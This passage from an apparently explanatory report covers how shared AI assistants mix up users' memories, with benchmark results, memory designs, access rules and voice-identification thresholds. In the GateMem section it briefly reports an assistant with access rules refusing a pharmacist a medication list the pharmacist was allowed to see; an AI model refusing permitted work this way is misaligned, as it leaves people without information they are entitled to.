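| Hindsight | 46.0% | 40.8% | 20 |
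| Keyword search | 43.2% | 40.8% | 20 |
| HippoRAG | 39.7% | 42.9% | 21 |
| Embedding search | 38.0% | 46.9% | 23 |
| A-Mem | 35.1% | 46.9% | 23 |
| MemGPT | 28.2% | 28.6% | 14 |
| Mem0 | 25.7% | 20.4% | 10 |
| GraphRAG | 20.6% | 14.3% | 7 |

Keyword search and embedding search look through the original messages. On first-person questions, the best agent memory system, A-Mem, only tied with embedding search. The researchers take this as a sign that memory systems don't really model individual users. They may be right, but with 49 questions the margin of error is about 14 points either way, so the test could have missed a useful gain. Hindsight's lead over keyword search on all questions, 20 more correct answers out of about 715, could also be due to chance.

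The way the researchers selected questions lowers every score. An agent with ordinary retrieval tried each draft question. If it succeeded, a model made the question harder, and only questions the agent failed entered the test. A score of 46.0% therefore doesn't mean that an office assistant would get more than half of everyday questions wrong. The comparison between systems is more reliable, though the filter may have lowered some methods' scores more than others'. If the filtering agent searched much like the keyword baseline, the result for keyword search is even more impressive.

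### How an asker's own words get lost

*GroupMemBench* examines how all eight systems handled one first-person question. A compliance officer had written that Finance and Data Engineering needed to agree on the same formatting rules, and later asked who "I" needed aligned on them.

Keyword search ranked the officer's message second and embedding search ranked it seventh, and both led to the right answer. Hindsight had rewritten the message but kept the officer's name attached to the request, which also led to the right answer.

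A-Mem returned three messages on the topic, all by the same data analyst, and the agent gave no answer. HippoRAG returned similar requests from other employees, which the agent combined, telling the officer to consult QA and the template owners as well. Mem0 had reduced its stored items to little more than the name of the project phase, so the agent guessed likely departments.

The HippoRAG answer is an example of persona drift in an office. Every team on the list came from a real message, so the officer would have had little reason to doubt it. This is a single example chosen to illustrate the problem, but the overall figures are consistent with it. Depending on the system, the search failed to find the supporting message for 41% to 79% of the questions. The search found the message but the model still answered wrongly for only 7% to 24%.

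Later studies suggest that a newer model doesn't fix this by itself. Keyword search scored 43.2% with GPT-5, and Zheng, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *SpeakerMem-R1*, measured it at 44.6% with DeepSeek-V4-Flash and 46.2% with GPT-5.6-luna. Their memory system, built around speakers, scored 3.3 points higher than keyword search with DeepSeek-V4-Flash but 3.5 points lower with GPT-5.6-luna.

A different memory system has scored well above the low results of May 2026. In *Propose, Verify, Commit*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2026) report 68.2% on all questions and 67.3% on the first-person ones, where the best of the other memory systems they ran got 46.9%. Their system keeps each original message with its author, tracks which statements are out of date, and lets the model search several times before it answers. They didn't test the author labels separately, so the gain may come mostly from the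 other changes.

### Why the car and the office seem to disagree

According to *VehicleMemBench*, interference between users is not the main difficulty. According to *GroupMemBench*, memory systems fail to take the speaker into account. An obvious explanation would be that the car test names its speakers and the office test doesn't, but this turns out to be wrong:

| | Car | Office |
|---|---|---|
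| Does the record name the speakers? | Yes, at every turn | Yes, on every message |
| Does the assistant know who is asking? | Only if the request reveals it | Yes, as a separate input |
| People in each group | 3 | 6 to 18 |
| Did questions have to defeat a baseline? | No | Yes |

The requests in the car probably reveal who is asking in most cases, but the paper doesn't include a sample request to confirm this. The published instructions for the agent have a place for the text of the request but none for the asker's name. However, the requests average about 38 tokens, which is long enough to include a name. Without a clue to the asker, no agent could expect to get more than half of the conflicts right, and Gemini got 67.8% right with its own summaries.

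Much of the disagreement comes from what each group of researchers compared. The car study compared kinds of request to find the hardest, while the office study tested whether a memory system does better than a plain search. The office data can also be used to compare kinds of request, and there too, resolving "I" was not the hardest part. Excluding questions that had no answer in the chat, all eight systems scored at least as well on first-person questions as they did overall. Embedding search scored 46.9% on first-person questions and 31.4% overall, while Hindsight scored 40.8% and 40.4%.

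Questions about changed decisions were harder, and no system got more than 27.1% of them right. Questions about ambiguous terms were also hard, and the best system scored 37.7%. The right answer to these also depends on who is asking, because "token" may mean a piece of text to one colleague and a login credential to another. An assistant can therefore fail to consider who is asking even when the question never uses the word "I".

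Whether the software keeps speakers' names when it saves a conversation probably matters too. In the car test, the researchers told the model to record conflicts between users and to start each labelled entry with a name, as in "Gary_instrument_panel_color". The general-purpose systems in the office test had no such instructions, and the compliance officer's request shows how they can lose track of a speaker. LightMem's poor score on conflicts fits this explanation, but Mem0's results don't, because conflicts were its best category in the car test when it ran with Gemini.

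Both tests name the speakers, unlike the record in Ana and Ben's kitchen. A builder could measure how much the names affect the results by deleting them from the car test's histories and rerunning its 149 conflict requests. This is feasible because the test's data are public and its scoring needs no judge.

### Which test suits which product

An assistant that controls heating, lights or a car should have a test based on final settings, because this kind of test is the easiest to score and its results are the hardest to dispute. The builder should include the run with the correct memory and record whose preference each wrong setting matches.

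Comparing results with and without another user's session works well for an assistant that reuses earlier work, such as saved queries, household routines or a standing shopping order. It is also the best way to investigate a complaint. If Ana reports a strange result, the builder can restore the stored state, remove Ben's sessions and run her request again.

To test an assistant in a group chat, the builder should write questions that name the person asking, and should always run a keyword search over the original messages for comparison. A memory system that does no better than the search isn't worth using. The builder should include ordinary questions alongside difficult ones, because a set made up only of questions that one system has already failed can't give a realistic failure rate.

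An assistant used by people talking over each other in a room needs a live test. *μ-Bench* counts a session as a success only if the assistant handles everyone's request correctly and respects their privacy. The best voice assistants succeeded in 62.2% of sessions without tools and 65.4% with them. The success rate of one open model, MiniCPM-o 4.5, rose from 19.4% to only 31.4% when the researchers removed overlapping speech, identified each speaker, and supplied cues to what was meant.

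If users have different permissions to see information or take actions, the builder also needs to test whether the assistant respects them. *MSI-Bench* checks whether an assistant acts on one speaker's request when the decision belongs to another, who may have approved, refused or not yet decided. *GateMem* (2026) tests shared memory in institutions, including whether the assistant shares information only with people allowed to see it and stops using it after it is deleted.

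Most advice and recommendations have no right answer to check against, so the builder has to judge which user an answer suits. The test should still include a few requests with checkable answers, because these can show that users' histories have been merged even when the advice doesn't.

A reasonable test for Ana, Ben and Cleo would start with six conventions each, two of every type. Some should be about another member of the household, as when Ben mentions that Ana no longer likes mushrooms. Software that files every statement under its speaker would record the dislike as Ben's, whereas Zheng and colleagues store who made a statement separately from whom it concerns. The tester pairs each convention with three later requests from people it doesn't apply to, and runs each request with no earlier session, with a neutral one and with the full one. All 162 runs start from the same saved state.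 The tester counts a case as contamination if the result is wrong only after the full session, and repeats those cases a few times to rule out chance.

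## Keeping each person's history and profile apart

A builder can keep Ben's preference for steak from affecting Ana's dinner suggestions by giving each person a separate memory store. Another option is to use a single store and label every entry with the person who said it and the person it concerns. The builder can also switch off personal memory whenever several people share a session.

Separate stores are the easiest to audit, because a search of Ana's store can't return anything Ben said. A marked store can answer questions about the whole household and hold what one person said about another. Going without personal memory works even when the software can't tell who is speaking, but it makes answers blander. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, describes a similar dilemma among AI agents that work together. If the agents share all their memory, private information leaks,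 but if each has its own store, none can use what another has learned.

### A separate store for each person

The Adaptive Friend Agent, which Al-Ratrout and colleagues built and used in their interleaved test, has a separate store for each user. This is what happens when Ana asks it what to cook on Saturday:

1. The software matches her voice to a stored user ID, or creates a new ID if no voice matches.
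2. The ID opens two tables, one with Ana's recent conversations (up to ten) and one with summaries of her older ones. The software takes the three stored items closest to her question.
3. It puts those items, her profile and her question into one prompt, and the model answers.
4. GPT-4o updates her profile with any new personal details in her question, and the revised profile applies from her next question.
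5. After her tenth conversation, a summary by GPT-4o replaces all ten.

If the ID is right, everything after the first step uses only Ana's data. Ben's turns about beef, which outranked hers in the pooled store, aren't in the collection the software searches. A builder should follow the same order, selecting the person first and then ranking that person's items.

The profile updates in step 4 added only one percentage point to PAA in the interleaved test. They seemed to matter more when Al-Ratrout and colleagues tested one user at a time. GPT-4o's score for using words from the profile rose from 0.305 with a fixed profile to 0.374 with an updating one. Some of that gain may be repetition, though, because an updating profile picks up wording from the user's questions.

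The design has no field for whom a statement concerns, so if Ben mentions that Ana no longer likes mushrooms, the dislike could end up in his profile. And if he tells the assistant that the flat is eating at seven, Ana's store won't contain that information. Old preferences can also linger. In the researchers' example, someone drops a hobby and never mentions it again, so it stays in the profile indefinitely. They plan to add periodic reviews and let users make corrections, but haven't built either.

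### HARMONI, a robot for nursing homes

*HARMONI* (Malécot, Rahimi and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar design to a robot that talks to several residents in one room. The robot finds faces with a camera, uses lip movements to work out who is speaking, and looks up that person's face in a database. It then loads the speaker's profile and related memories. One model call writes the reply while another updates the profile.

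Unlike the Adaptive Friend Agent, HARMONI also retrieves memories about the other people in view. This helps the robot follow a conversation between residents, but it means one person's prompt can include another's memories even when they are stored separately. If Ben is in view when Ana asks about dinner, the prompt could mention his love of steak.

The researchers tested the parts of the system separately. On 45 videos, each showing one to four people from a pool of six, the robot identified the speaker 89.6% of the time. It retrieved the right profile 97.9% of the time according to the paper's main results, but a caption gives 80%. If the higher figure covers only cases where the robot had identified the speaker correctly, both steps succeeded about 88% of the time.

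The quality of the profile updates depended heavily on the model. On long conversations between two people, GPT-4o missed 2% of the turns that contained something to record, Gemma 3 12B missed 17%, and Llama 3 70B missed 91%. A builder who uses a weak model for this step could keep the profiles separate but record almost nothing in them. Using two model calls also gave better profiles than doing both jobs in one call. When the model was given only the latest turn, a judge model scored the profiles at 8.37 with two calls and 6.81 with one, although a measure of word overlap hardly changed.

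Finally, 20 people aged 65 to 91 each used the system for 15 minutes. They gave it an average of 82.4 on a standard usability scale, where the researchers treat 72 as acceptable. The system had trouble with exact appointment times and often replaced them with words like "soon". None of these tests counted how often a reply drew on another resident's profile, so HARMONI shows that the design is workable but does not measure how well it prevents drift.

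### One store with every entry marked

*SpeakerMem-R1*, the September 2026 system by Zheng and colleagues, keeps everyone's conversation in one store. The first of its two tracks holds every message word for word, with its speaker, time and channel. No language model is involved in saving these messages, so none can paraphrase them or drop the speaker's name.

The second track holds records that a model derives from the messages. Each record has eight fields:

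record = (content, source, owner, scope, event, time, state, reference)

The source is the person who made a statement, and the owner is the person it concerns. When Ben mentions that Ana no longer likes mushrooms, Ben is the source and Ana is the owner. The scope is either one person or the group, and the reference points to Ben's original message. Personal records cover stable facts about people and what others have observed about them. Group records cover joint events and decisions, and the group's norms.

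A model called the Writer reads each batch of messages and decides whether to add a record, update one or do nothing. Ordinary code then checks the decision and attaches the reference. For an update, the software adds a new record and links it to the old one, which is never overwritten, so the full sequence of changes remains available.

The software identifies whose records a question requires and searches each person's separately. For "What can we all eat on Sunday?", it searches the records of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Each person has a separate limit on the number of results, so Ben's records can't crowd out the others' just because he talks more.

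Zheng and colleagues tested the system on group conversations with two language models. SocialMemBench covers social relations and norms, and EverMemBench covers collaboration across several groups:

| Test and language model | SpeakerMem-R1 | Best other memory method | Whole history in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 69.2% | 56.8% (A-Mem) | 69.4% |
| SocialMemBench, GPT-5.6-luna | 64.4% | 61.3% (HippoRAG) | 71.3% |
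| EverMemBench, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 61.9% | 52.5% (keyword search) | Too long |
| EverMemBench, GPT-5.6-luna | 60.0% | 57.6% (HippoRAG) | Too long |

The large leads with DeepSeek shrink to about 3 and 2 points with GPT-5.6-luna. If the two systems' answers were independent, the margins of error would be about 4 and 3 points, so these smaller leads could be due to chance. On *GroupMemBench*, the test built on office chats, SpeakerMem-R1 scored lower than a plain keyword search with the same model. The DeepSeek results also come from the better of two settings. An optional extra search raised the EverMemBench score slightly but lowered the SocialMemBench score from 69.2% to 64.9%. A builder would have to choose a setting without knowing the answers.

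The case for keeping both tracks is stronger, because accuracy fell on all three tests when the researchers removed either one. Accuracy also fell when they removed only the personal records or only the group records.

The researchers also trained a small Writer, Qwen2.5-3B, to run locally. With this Writer the system answered 68.2% of 305 questions correctly, compared with 71.5% when a much larger model wrote the records. Part of the training reward is useful for any test of a shared memory. It scores the records for each owner separately, then combines the average with the worst score:

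score = 0.8 × average + 0.2 × worst

If the records for Ana and Ben each score 0.9 and Cleo's score 0.3, the average is 0.70 but the combined score is 0.62. In the combined score, good records for the people who talk most only partly offset bad ones for someone who rarely speaks.

Labelling entries doesn't stop the model from misusing them. Hu and colleagues' agents sometimes applied another user's preference despite its label. For a question that concerns only Ana, it is safer to leave Ben's tastes out of the prompt. The labels must also attribute entries to the right person, which Zheng and colleagues list as one of their assumptions.

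### Rules about who may read what

Access rules are one way to exclude memory entries. *Collaborative Memory* (Rezazadeh, Li and colleagues, 2025) sets out such rules for organisations where several users share several AI agents. Each user has a private memory tier, and a shared tier holds material that may help others. Every entry permanently records when the system created it, for which user, and which agents and data sources contributed to it.

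Suppose agent *a* is serving user *u* at time *t*. It may read entry *m* only if both of these hold:

agents that contributed to m ⊆ agents that u may use at time t
data sources behind m ⊆ data sources that a may use at time t

The symbol ⊆ means that everything in the set on the left is also in the set on the right. The system checks permissions both when it saves an entry and when it reads one, so if Ana disconnects her calendar from the kitchen assistant, the assistant immediately loses access to every entry that drew on the calendar.

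In a kitchen, though, these two conditions do little to prevent drift. Ben's remark about ribeye came through the kitchen assistant, which Ana may also use, and it involved no restricted data. Both conditions hold, so the assistant may read the remark when it answers her. Ben's taste stays out of Ana's answers only if the software stored it in his private tier. Ana is allowed to know that her flatmate likes steak, but drift depends on whether the information is about her, which access rules don't check.

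Shared memory saves work when the answer is the same for everyone. Rezazadeh and colleagues had five simulated users ask questions about news articles. When half the questions overlapped, shared memory cut the number of searches and other calls to data sources by up to 61% compared with separate memories, and average accuracy stayed above 90%. A household could expect a similar benefit for questions like when the bins go out, but not for questions like what to cook, where the answer depends on who is asking.

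Ordinary code should enforce the rules that keep users' data apart, because a model may ignore an instruction. *AIM* (2026) describes a memory system that blocks other people's private memories in the search index, so the search can't return them whatever the model does. This protects only the memories the system has classified as private.

*GateMem* shows how far current systems are from reliable access control. Its household part has 23 simulated homes, with an average of about ten people each, including residents, carers, guests and cleaners. The assistant is told who is asking and what the access policy is. It has to answer legitimate questions, withhold protected facts, and behave as if it had forgotten anything that a user asked it to delete. These are the household results, with GPT-5.4 before the slash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro after it:

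| Memory method | Legitimate questions answered correctly | Access failures | Deletion failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history in the prompt | 73.4% / 85.3% | 16.8% / 17.9% | 11.4% / 2.2% |
| Plain retrieval | 51.1% / 58.2% | 19.0% / 19.0% | 10.9% / 12.0% |
| Retrieval with access rules | 39.1% / 41.3% | 14.7% / 19.6% | 14.1% / 12.5% |
| A-Mem | 51.1% / 57.1% | 20.1% / 25.0% | 10.9% / 9.2% |
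| Mem0 | 25.5% / 19.6% | 10.3% / 15.2% | 9.2% / 15.8% |

Adding access rules to plain retrieval lowered usefulness by 12 to 17 points with no clear gain in safety, since each rate is based on 184 questions and has a margin of error of around 5 points. The rules worked better in the medical part, where they cut GPT-5.4's access failures from 25.0% to 10.9%, but correct answers also fell from 64.8% to 37.1%. In one medical case, the version with access rules refused to show a pharmacist a current medication list that the pharmacist was allowed to see.

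Putting the whole history in the prompt gave the most useful answers. However, a household's history in this test is only about 5,500 tokens (224 turns of about 25 tokens). A student in Jain and colleagues' study would have reached that length in less than three days, so real homes will soon need some form of retrieval. *GateMem*'s deletion results also cover only what the assistant reveals, not whether the deleted fact is still in a database, summary or cache.

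### Leaving personal memory out of shared sessions

OpenAI took the most cautious approach with ChatGPT group chats, which it released worldwide in November 2025. Tech Edition (2025) reported that ChatGPT neither used nor created personal memories in these chats. According to MacRumors' *ChatGPT Group Chats Now Available Worldwide* (2025), OpenAI said it would not share the chat creator's memory with anyone in the group.

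OpenAI is now retiring the feature. According to its article *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*, nobody has been able to create or join a new group chat since 9 July 2026. Existing chats are read-only in the UK, while people elsewhere can still send messages for now. OpenAI says it is doing this to simplify the product, and doesn't mention memory as a reason.

OpenAI left personal memory out of group chats even though ChatGPT could identify who was asking. According to OpenAI's launch post, ChatGPT chose a model based on the plan of the person it was replying to and counted the reply towards that person's limit. It could have used the same information to load that person's profile. But other people in the chat would have read the personalised reply, which is a good reason not to load the profile.

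The drawback of this separation is that everybody has to keep explaining themselves. In *Feature Request*, a post on OpenAI's community forum, a user complained of repeating the same context and being treated "like a stranger". That is one person's experience, but in *PEC-Home*, GPT-4o almost never got the shortest requests right without past commands.

The user proposed that ChatGPT avoid mixing identities by automatically loading the memory of whoever created the group, but this design would cause persona drift for everyone else. If Ben created the chat, Ana would get answers based on Ben's profile.

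Even when an assistant leaves out personal memory, its context still includes what people say during the session. If Ben has just spent ten minutes discussing ribeye in a group chat, his messages are still there when Ana asks about dinner. The software has to keep the sender's name on each message, however it handles long-term memory.

### Cleaning a conversation before saving it

Some shared stores are worth keeping because people can reuse each other's work. Yang and colleagues, in *No Attacker Needed*, tried to make such a store safer with a method called Sanitized Shared Interaction. Before the software saves an exchange, a language model rewrites it to keep the request, the facts and the steps of the solution, and to remove personal preferences, formatting instructions, private meanings of words and personal ways of working. If the model can't safely separate the two, the software saves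 nothing.

The researchers repeated their contamination tests with this cleaning step. The table gives the share of runs in which an earlier user's convention changed a later user's result, before and after cleaning:

| Type of convention | Slack | eICU | MIMIC-III |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 57% → 6% | 71% → 33% | 60% → 41% |
| Meaning | Near zero after cleaning | 89% → 63% | 59% → 28% |
| Data handling | Near zero after cleaning | 67% → 7% | 69% → 47% |
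| Procedure | Near zero after cleaning | 64% → 50% | 44% → 41% |

Cleaning works well in Slack because the store contains only conversation, so once the sentence stating a convention is removed, the convention isn't recorded anywhere else. The hospital agent's store, used for eICU and MIMIC-III, also contains code. The cleaning step rewrites the text around the code but leaves the convention in the code, which the agent copies when it gets a similar question.

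The same thing can happen with a saved household routine. Suppose Ben asks for a reminder an hour before dinner and adds that by "dinner" he means nine o'clock. The assistant saves his request along with this command:

`remind("Start cooking", time="20:00")`

The cleaning step removes Ben's definition of dinner. The saved request now reads "Remind me an hour before dinner", but the command still contains eight o'clock. When Ana makes the same request, the assistant finds a perfect match and reuses the command, although she eats at seven. Cleaning may have made matters worse, because it removed the only visible sign that the time was Ben's and made his request look more like hers.

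A convention like this one appears in one place, so a program could find it and replace the fixed time with a lookup. The hospital agent's rounding rules and date limits are similar. Procedures are harder to clean because no single line contains them, and they affect the order of the steps and how the code combines tables. This explains why cleaning barely helped with procedures on MIMIC-III.

How much the agent relies on old code also matters. MIMIC-III has 17 tables, and more than half of its questions require the agent to join at least three. Writing new code for these questions is difficult, so the agent copies more old code. On the simpler eICU database, cleaning almost eliminated errors from data-handling conventions, even though the conventions were much the same as in MIMIC-III.

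Yang and colleagues suggest saving a cleaned description of the task and writing new code each time. They also suggest labelling each saved item with its user, task and scope, and checking it again before reusing it for another person's request. They didn't test these ideas. For a household assistant, writing new commands seems the best choice, since a command like "set a reminder" is easy for a model to write. A builder should use the cleaning step only for the shared store, because cleaning deliberately removes preferences, which make up most of a personal profile.

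### Facts that belong to the household

Some facts should reach everyone. If Cleo tells the assistant that dinner in the flat is at seven this week, Ana shouldn't have to tell it again. The assistant's builder therefore needs a rule for what goes into the shared store.

A statement is personal if it concerns one person's tastes, health, habits or plans. It is shared if it concerns something the household has in common, such as the dinner time, the bin day or the Wi-Fi password. The word "we" is a useful clue that a statement is shared, though people also use it for a couple or a group of friends. If a statement isn't clearly personal or shared, the assistant should treat it as the speaker's own until somebody confirms that it applies to others.

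| Statement | Speaker | Subject | Kind | Where the assistant uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I'm vegetarian." | Ana | Ana | Personal | Ana's requests and shared meals |
| "Ana's gone off mushrooms." | Ben | Ana | Personal, second-hand | The same, unless Ana contradicts it |
| "We're eating at seven this week." | Cleo | Household | Shared until Sunday | Everyone's requests |
| "Dinner's at nine." | Ben | Not stated | Unclear | Ben's requests only |

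The reason for keeping unclear statements personal is that the two possible mistakes aren't equally bad. If the assistant withholds a shared fact, Ana gets a vaguer answer or has to answer a question. If it shares a personal fact, she gets a wrong answer and may not notice. Let p be the chance that an unclear statement applies to everyone, W the harm from wrongly sharing it and B the harm from wrongly withholding it. Sharing is the better choice only if:

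p > W / (W + B)

If a wrong answer is four times as bad as a vague one, the assistant should share the statement only when it is more than 80% likely to apply to everyone. Few remarks like "Dinner's at nine" meet that threshold. The assistant can also ask Ben whether he means everyone, preferably when the dinner time next matters to someone else.

Shared facts can conflict with personal ones. *Not All Memories Are Equal* (2026) proposes a memory system for teams that tracks which team and individual memories are still valid, and favours those that fit the team's current consensus. That would work for dinner times, since Cleo has announced that dinner is at seven this week, even if Ben usually means a different time by "dinner". It would work badly for tastes, because it would favour Ana and Cleo's vegetarian preference even when answering Ben, who still wants steak.

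### Ana's Saturday dinner in the corrected design

The best arrangement for this flat is a private store for each person and a small one they share. Every entry should record its speaker, its subject, how long it applies and the message it came from. This combines the Adaptive Friend Agent's separation with SpeakerMem-R1's labels, but no study has tested the combination.

Ana asks again what she should cook on Saturday. The software identifies her and searches only the entries about her and the household, so it can no longer retrieve Ben's questions about beef in place of her statement that she is vegetarian. Her profile also contains Ben's remark about mushrooms, because it was about her. The assistant suggests making an aubergine curry and starting at six, since the flat is eating at seven.

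Ben had also asked how much beef he needed because six people were coming to dinner. The guests might be his or the whole flat's, so the entry is unclear and stays with him. If he later confirms that the dinner is for everyone, the entry becomes a shared fact for that Saturday. The answer to Ana's question should then cater for the larger group and include something gluten-free for Cleo.

The software sometimes needs to search for entries about someone other than the person asking. When Ana wants a recipe for Ben's birthday, it should look up the entries about Ben that she is allowed to see, and save her request as something she said about him. If it recorded the request as Ana's own taste, it would again suggest the wrong food for her next Saturday dinner.

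### Repairing a mixed profile

An assistant that has been in use for months may already have a mixed profile. Suppose Ana and Ben have been sharing a login, and on Wednesday the software replaced "vegetarian" with "likes steak" in their profile. If Ana gave up being vegetarian, the new entry is right and should stay. If Ben asked about ribeye, the software should restore "vegetarian" for Ana and assign "likes steak" to Ben. The profile looks the same in both cases, so choosing correctly requires a record of who spoke on Wednesday.

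With such a record, the builder can repair the profile in this order:

1. Stop the automatic updates and save a copy of everything the assistant has stored, so that new conversations don't change the evidence.
2. Trace each profile entry and summary back to its original messages.
3. Add a speaker to each message from login records, voice matches or the users' own recollection. Don't let a model guess from the topic, because it would probably assign every mention of steak to Ben, including Ana's request for his birthday.
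4. Decide whom each message concerns, and whether it is personal, shared or unclear.
5. Build new profiles from the labelled messages in date order. Deleting "likes steak" from the old profile wouldn't bring back "vegetarian".
6. Set aside any message whose speaker nobody can identify, and use it for no one.
7. Delete the old summaries, search entries, cached answers and saved routines, and create new ones from the labelled messages.
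8. Let Ana and Ben check their own profiles, then run the swap test. Include yes-or-no questions about the deleted facts, since *GateMem* found that these easily led assistants to confirm something they should have forgotten.

According to OpenAI's help page on ChatGPT's memory, the option "Don't mention this again" makes future references less likely but doesn't delete the original source. Deleting the remembered information and turning memory off also leaves past chats in place. If an assistant still has the old messages without correct labels, it can derive a wrong fact from them again, even after the user has deleted it from memory. The page also says that sources may be listed below a reply, which can help a user find the chat that a mistaken detail came from.

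Keeping a record for repairs conflicts with keeping as little data as possible. The Adaptive Friend Agent empties its table of recent conversations after every tenth one, which saves space and limits what a thief could read, but leaves nothing to repair a mixed summary from. SpeakerMem-R1 can trace every derived record to its messages, but it has to store all of them. A reasonable compromise is to keep the original messages for a fixed period, such as three months, and the speaker and subject labels on derived entries for as long as the entries exist.

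If the messages are gone, the builder should discard the mixed profile and ask Ana and Ben each to fill in a short onboarding profile. Some accurate details will be lost, but a few minutes of questions will produce more reliable profiles than guessing which details belonged to whom.

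## Recognising who is speaking and acting when unsure

Separate memory stores keep Ben's taste for steak out of Ana's dinner only if the assistant correctly identifies Ana when she asks. In a kitchen, that usually means recognising her voice. If the software mistakes her for Ben, it opens his store and answers her using his preferences, even if every later step works correctly.

### From a voice to a name

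Most voice identification follows the same five steps:

1. Enrolment: Ana says a few sentences, and the software records them under her name.
2. Embedding: A neural network turns the recordings into a list of numbers called a voice embedding or voiceprint. It works like the sentence embeddings in a memory search, but it captures how a voice sounds instead of what the words mean.
3. Comparison: When someone makes a request, the software computes an embedding of that recording and its cosine similarity to each stored voiceprint.
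4. Threshold: The software takes the closest voiceprint and checks whether the similarity reaches a set minimum.
5. Decision: If it does, the software treats the request as that person's. If it doesn't, the speaker counts as unknown or as someone new.

The choice of threshold determines which mistakes the software makes. Here are four requests with made-up similarities, and the result for a low and a high threshold:

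| Who is speaking | Similarity to Ana | To Ben | To Cleo | Threshold 0.30 | Threshold 0.45 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana, close to the device | 0.71 | 0.10 | 0.44 | Ana | Ana |
| Ana with a cold | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.31 | Ana | Unknown |
| Cleo, calling from the hall | 0.42 | 0.05 | 0.39 | Ana (wrong) | Unknown |
| Cleo's sister, visiting | 0.22 | 0.06 | 0.41 | Cleo (wrong) | Unknown |

With the low threshold, the assistant recognises Ana despite her cold, but it also mistakes Cleo for Ana and the sister for Cleo. With the high threshold, it avoids both mistakes but fails to recognise Ana with a cold or Cleo in the hall. No threshold gets all four right, because it would have to accept a similarity of 0.33 and reject one of 0.42.

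If the assistant mistakes Cleo for Ana, it gives Cleo an answer meant for Ana and saves what Cleo says to Ana's profile. Failing to recognise a known user can split that person's history across two profiles. The Adaptive Friend Agent, for example, gives any voice it can't match a new ID, so if a cold made Ana's voice unrecognisable, she would start again with an empty profile. Once she recovered, the assistant would go back to her original profile, which would be missing whatever she had said while ill.

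Splitting one user's history across two profiles is a milder error than merging two users' histories into one. If Ana's history is split, she gets bland answers rather than answers shaped by someone else's history, and joining the two profiles fixes the problem because everything in them is hers. Separating a merged profile is harder because it requires a record of who said what.

VoxPolyMem, the memory system for group conversations in *Beyond Dyadic Memory*, automatically joins one user's recordings when they have been filed under different IDs. After each session, it compares the groups of recordings under each ID and joins two only if the smaller is at most a third the size of the larger. Groups with several recordings must also be each other's best match and overlap in at least half of the smaller group's sessions. These rules are strict because a wrong join would treat two people as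 one. The system also keeps the original voiceprints.

### How well it works on real voices

Al-Ratrout and colleagues checked the Adaptive Friend Agent's voice identification with five synthetic voices, three male and two female, from a commercial speech generator. They enrolled each voice with five sentences and tested it on ten others. The software correctly identified the speaker of all 50 test sentences.

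This result is weak evidence of how well the software would work in a kitchen. Even for these five voices, 50 correct answers out of 50 are compatible with a true error rate of almost 6%, and that assumes the ten sentences from each voice count as independent tests. The speech was computer-generated, so the test didn't cover people who have colds or are shouting over an extractor fan. It also didn't include a mother and daughter who sound alike, or a child whose voice changes from year to year. Because the researchers enrolled every voice they tested, the software never had to reject a stranger.

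*Beyond Dyadic Memory* provides a harder test. VoxPolyMem starts with no enrolled voices and assigns an anonymous ID to each new one. The researchers ran it on their own synthetic conversations, on IEMOCAP (actors performing in pairs) and on AMI (recorded meetings). The table gives the share of utterances that it assigned to the right person:

| Recordings | Utterances | Voiceprints never change | Voiceprints adapt | Adapting, plus joining split users |
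|---|---|---|---|---|
| Synthetic conversations | 9,599 | 90.3% | 97.5% | 97.7% |
| IEMOCAP | 4,273 | 57.4% | 85.0% | 95.0% |
| AMI | 1,311 | 70.3% | 87.3% | 87.9% |

Both systems use the same kind of neural network, ECAPA-TDNN, so the drop from 100% to 87.9% probably comes more from the recordings and the lack of enrolment than from the network. Al-Ratrout and colleagues' synthetic voices had an average similarity of 0.858, whereas VoxPolyMem accepts a match at 0.35. A builder who chose a threshold from synthetic voices might set it far too high for real people.

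Recognising speakers in a kitchen could be even harder than in these tests, because the researchers told the software where each utterance began and ended, and used only AMI utterances that didn't overlap with anyone else's speech. The last column also includes corrections the system made after a session, too late for answers it had already given. But a system may do better if the household enrols everyone in advance than if it has to discover its users.

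At 87.9%, a household that makes 50 requests a day would have about 6 go to the wrong identity:

50 × (1 − 0.879) = 6.05

At IEMOCAP's 95.0%, the number would be 2 or 3. Some of the six errors would be splits, so fewer than six people would get an answer meant for someone else. But if one request in five contains a personal detail worth saving, roughly one detail a day would end up under the wrong identity.

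### A stricter threshold for saving than for reading

When the assistant saves something to the wrong profile, the mistake stays there and can affect many later answers, whereas reading the wrong profile spoils only one. This suggests the software should require more certainty about who is speaking before saving to a profile than before reading from it.

The rule for reading has the same form as the one for sharing unclear statements. Let q be the chance that a match is right, G the benefit of a personal answer over a neutral one, and W the harm of an answer that draws on the wrong person's details. The assistant should use the matched profile if:

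q > W / (W + G)

Saving has longer-lasting effects. Let k be the number of later answers that a correct entry improves before the person would have repeated the detail anyway, and n the number that a wrong entry spoils before someone removes it. The assistant should save the detail if:

q > nW / (nW + kG)

If an answer based on the wrong person's profile does twice as much harm as a correctly personalised answer does good, the assistant should read a profile when it is more than 67% sure who is speaking. If, in addition, an entry saved to the right profile improves 3 answers and one saved to the wrong profile spoils 12, the assistant should save an entry only when it is more than 89% sure.

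If n and k were equal, the two thresholds would be the same, so the argument depends on wrong entries doing harm for longer than right ones help. That seems likely in a home. Ana can repeat a remark the assistant fails to save, but if it saves the remark to Cleo's profile by mistake, Cleo has no reason to suspect it is there. A wrong entry can also overwrite a true one. The argument rests on assumptions about how much harm each error does, and no published test seems to have compared separate thresholds for reading and saving profiles.

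VoxPolyMem applies a similar rule to voiceprints. It accepts a match at 0.35 but adapts the stored voiceprint only at 0.40 or above, so that doubtful matches don't reinforce themselves. Each update gives the new recording a weight of 5%. If the software mistook Cleo for Ana ten times in a row and updated each time, about 40% of Ana's voiceprint would come from Cleo's voice (1 − 0.95^10), making the next mistake more likely. The researchers showed that adapting voiceprints helps but didn't test whether the stricter threshold does.

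A builder can estimate how likely a match is to be right by recording labelled requests from everyone in several test households, at different distances and with the television on, and counting how many matches are right in each range of similarity. This test is needed because a similarity of 0.67 doesn't mean a match is 67% likely to be right. If 70 out of 100 matches between 0.35 and 0.45 are right, that range is good enough for reading in this example but not for saving. When a match is doubtful, the software can hold the remark without assigning it to anyone, and file it if the speaker later confirms who they are.

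### Why the speech model shouldn't do this alone

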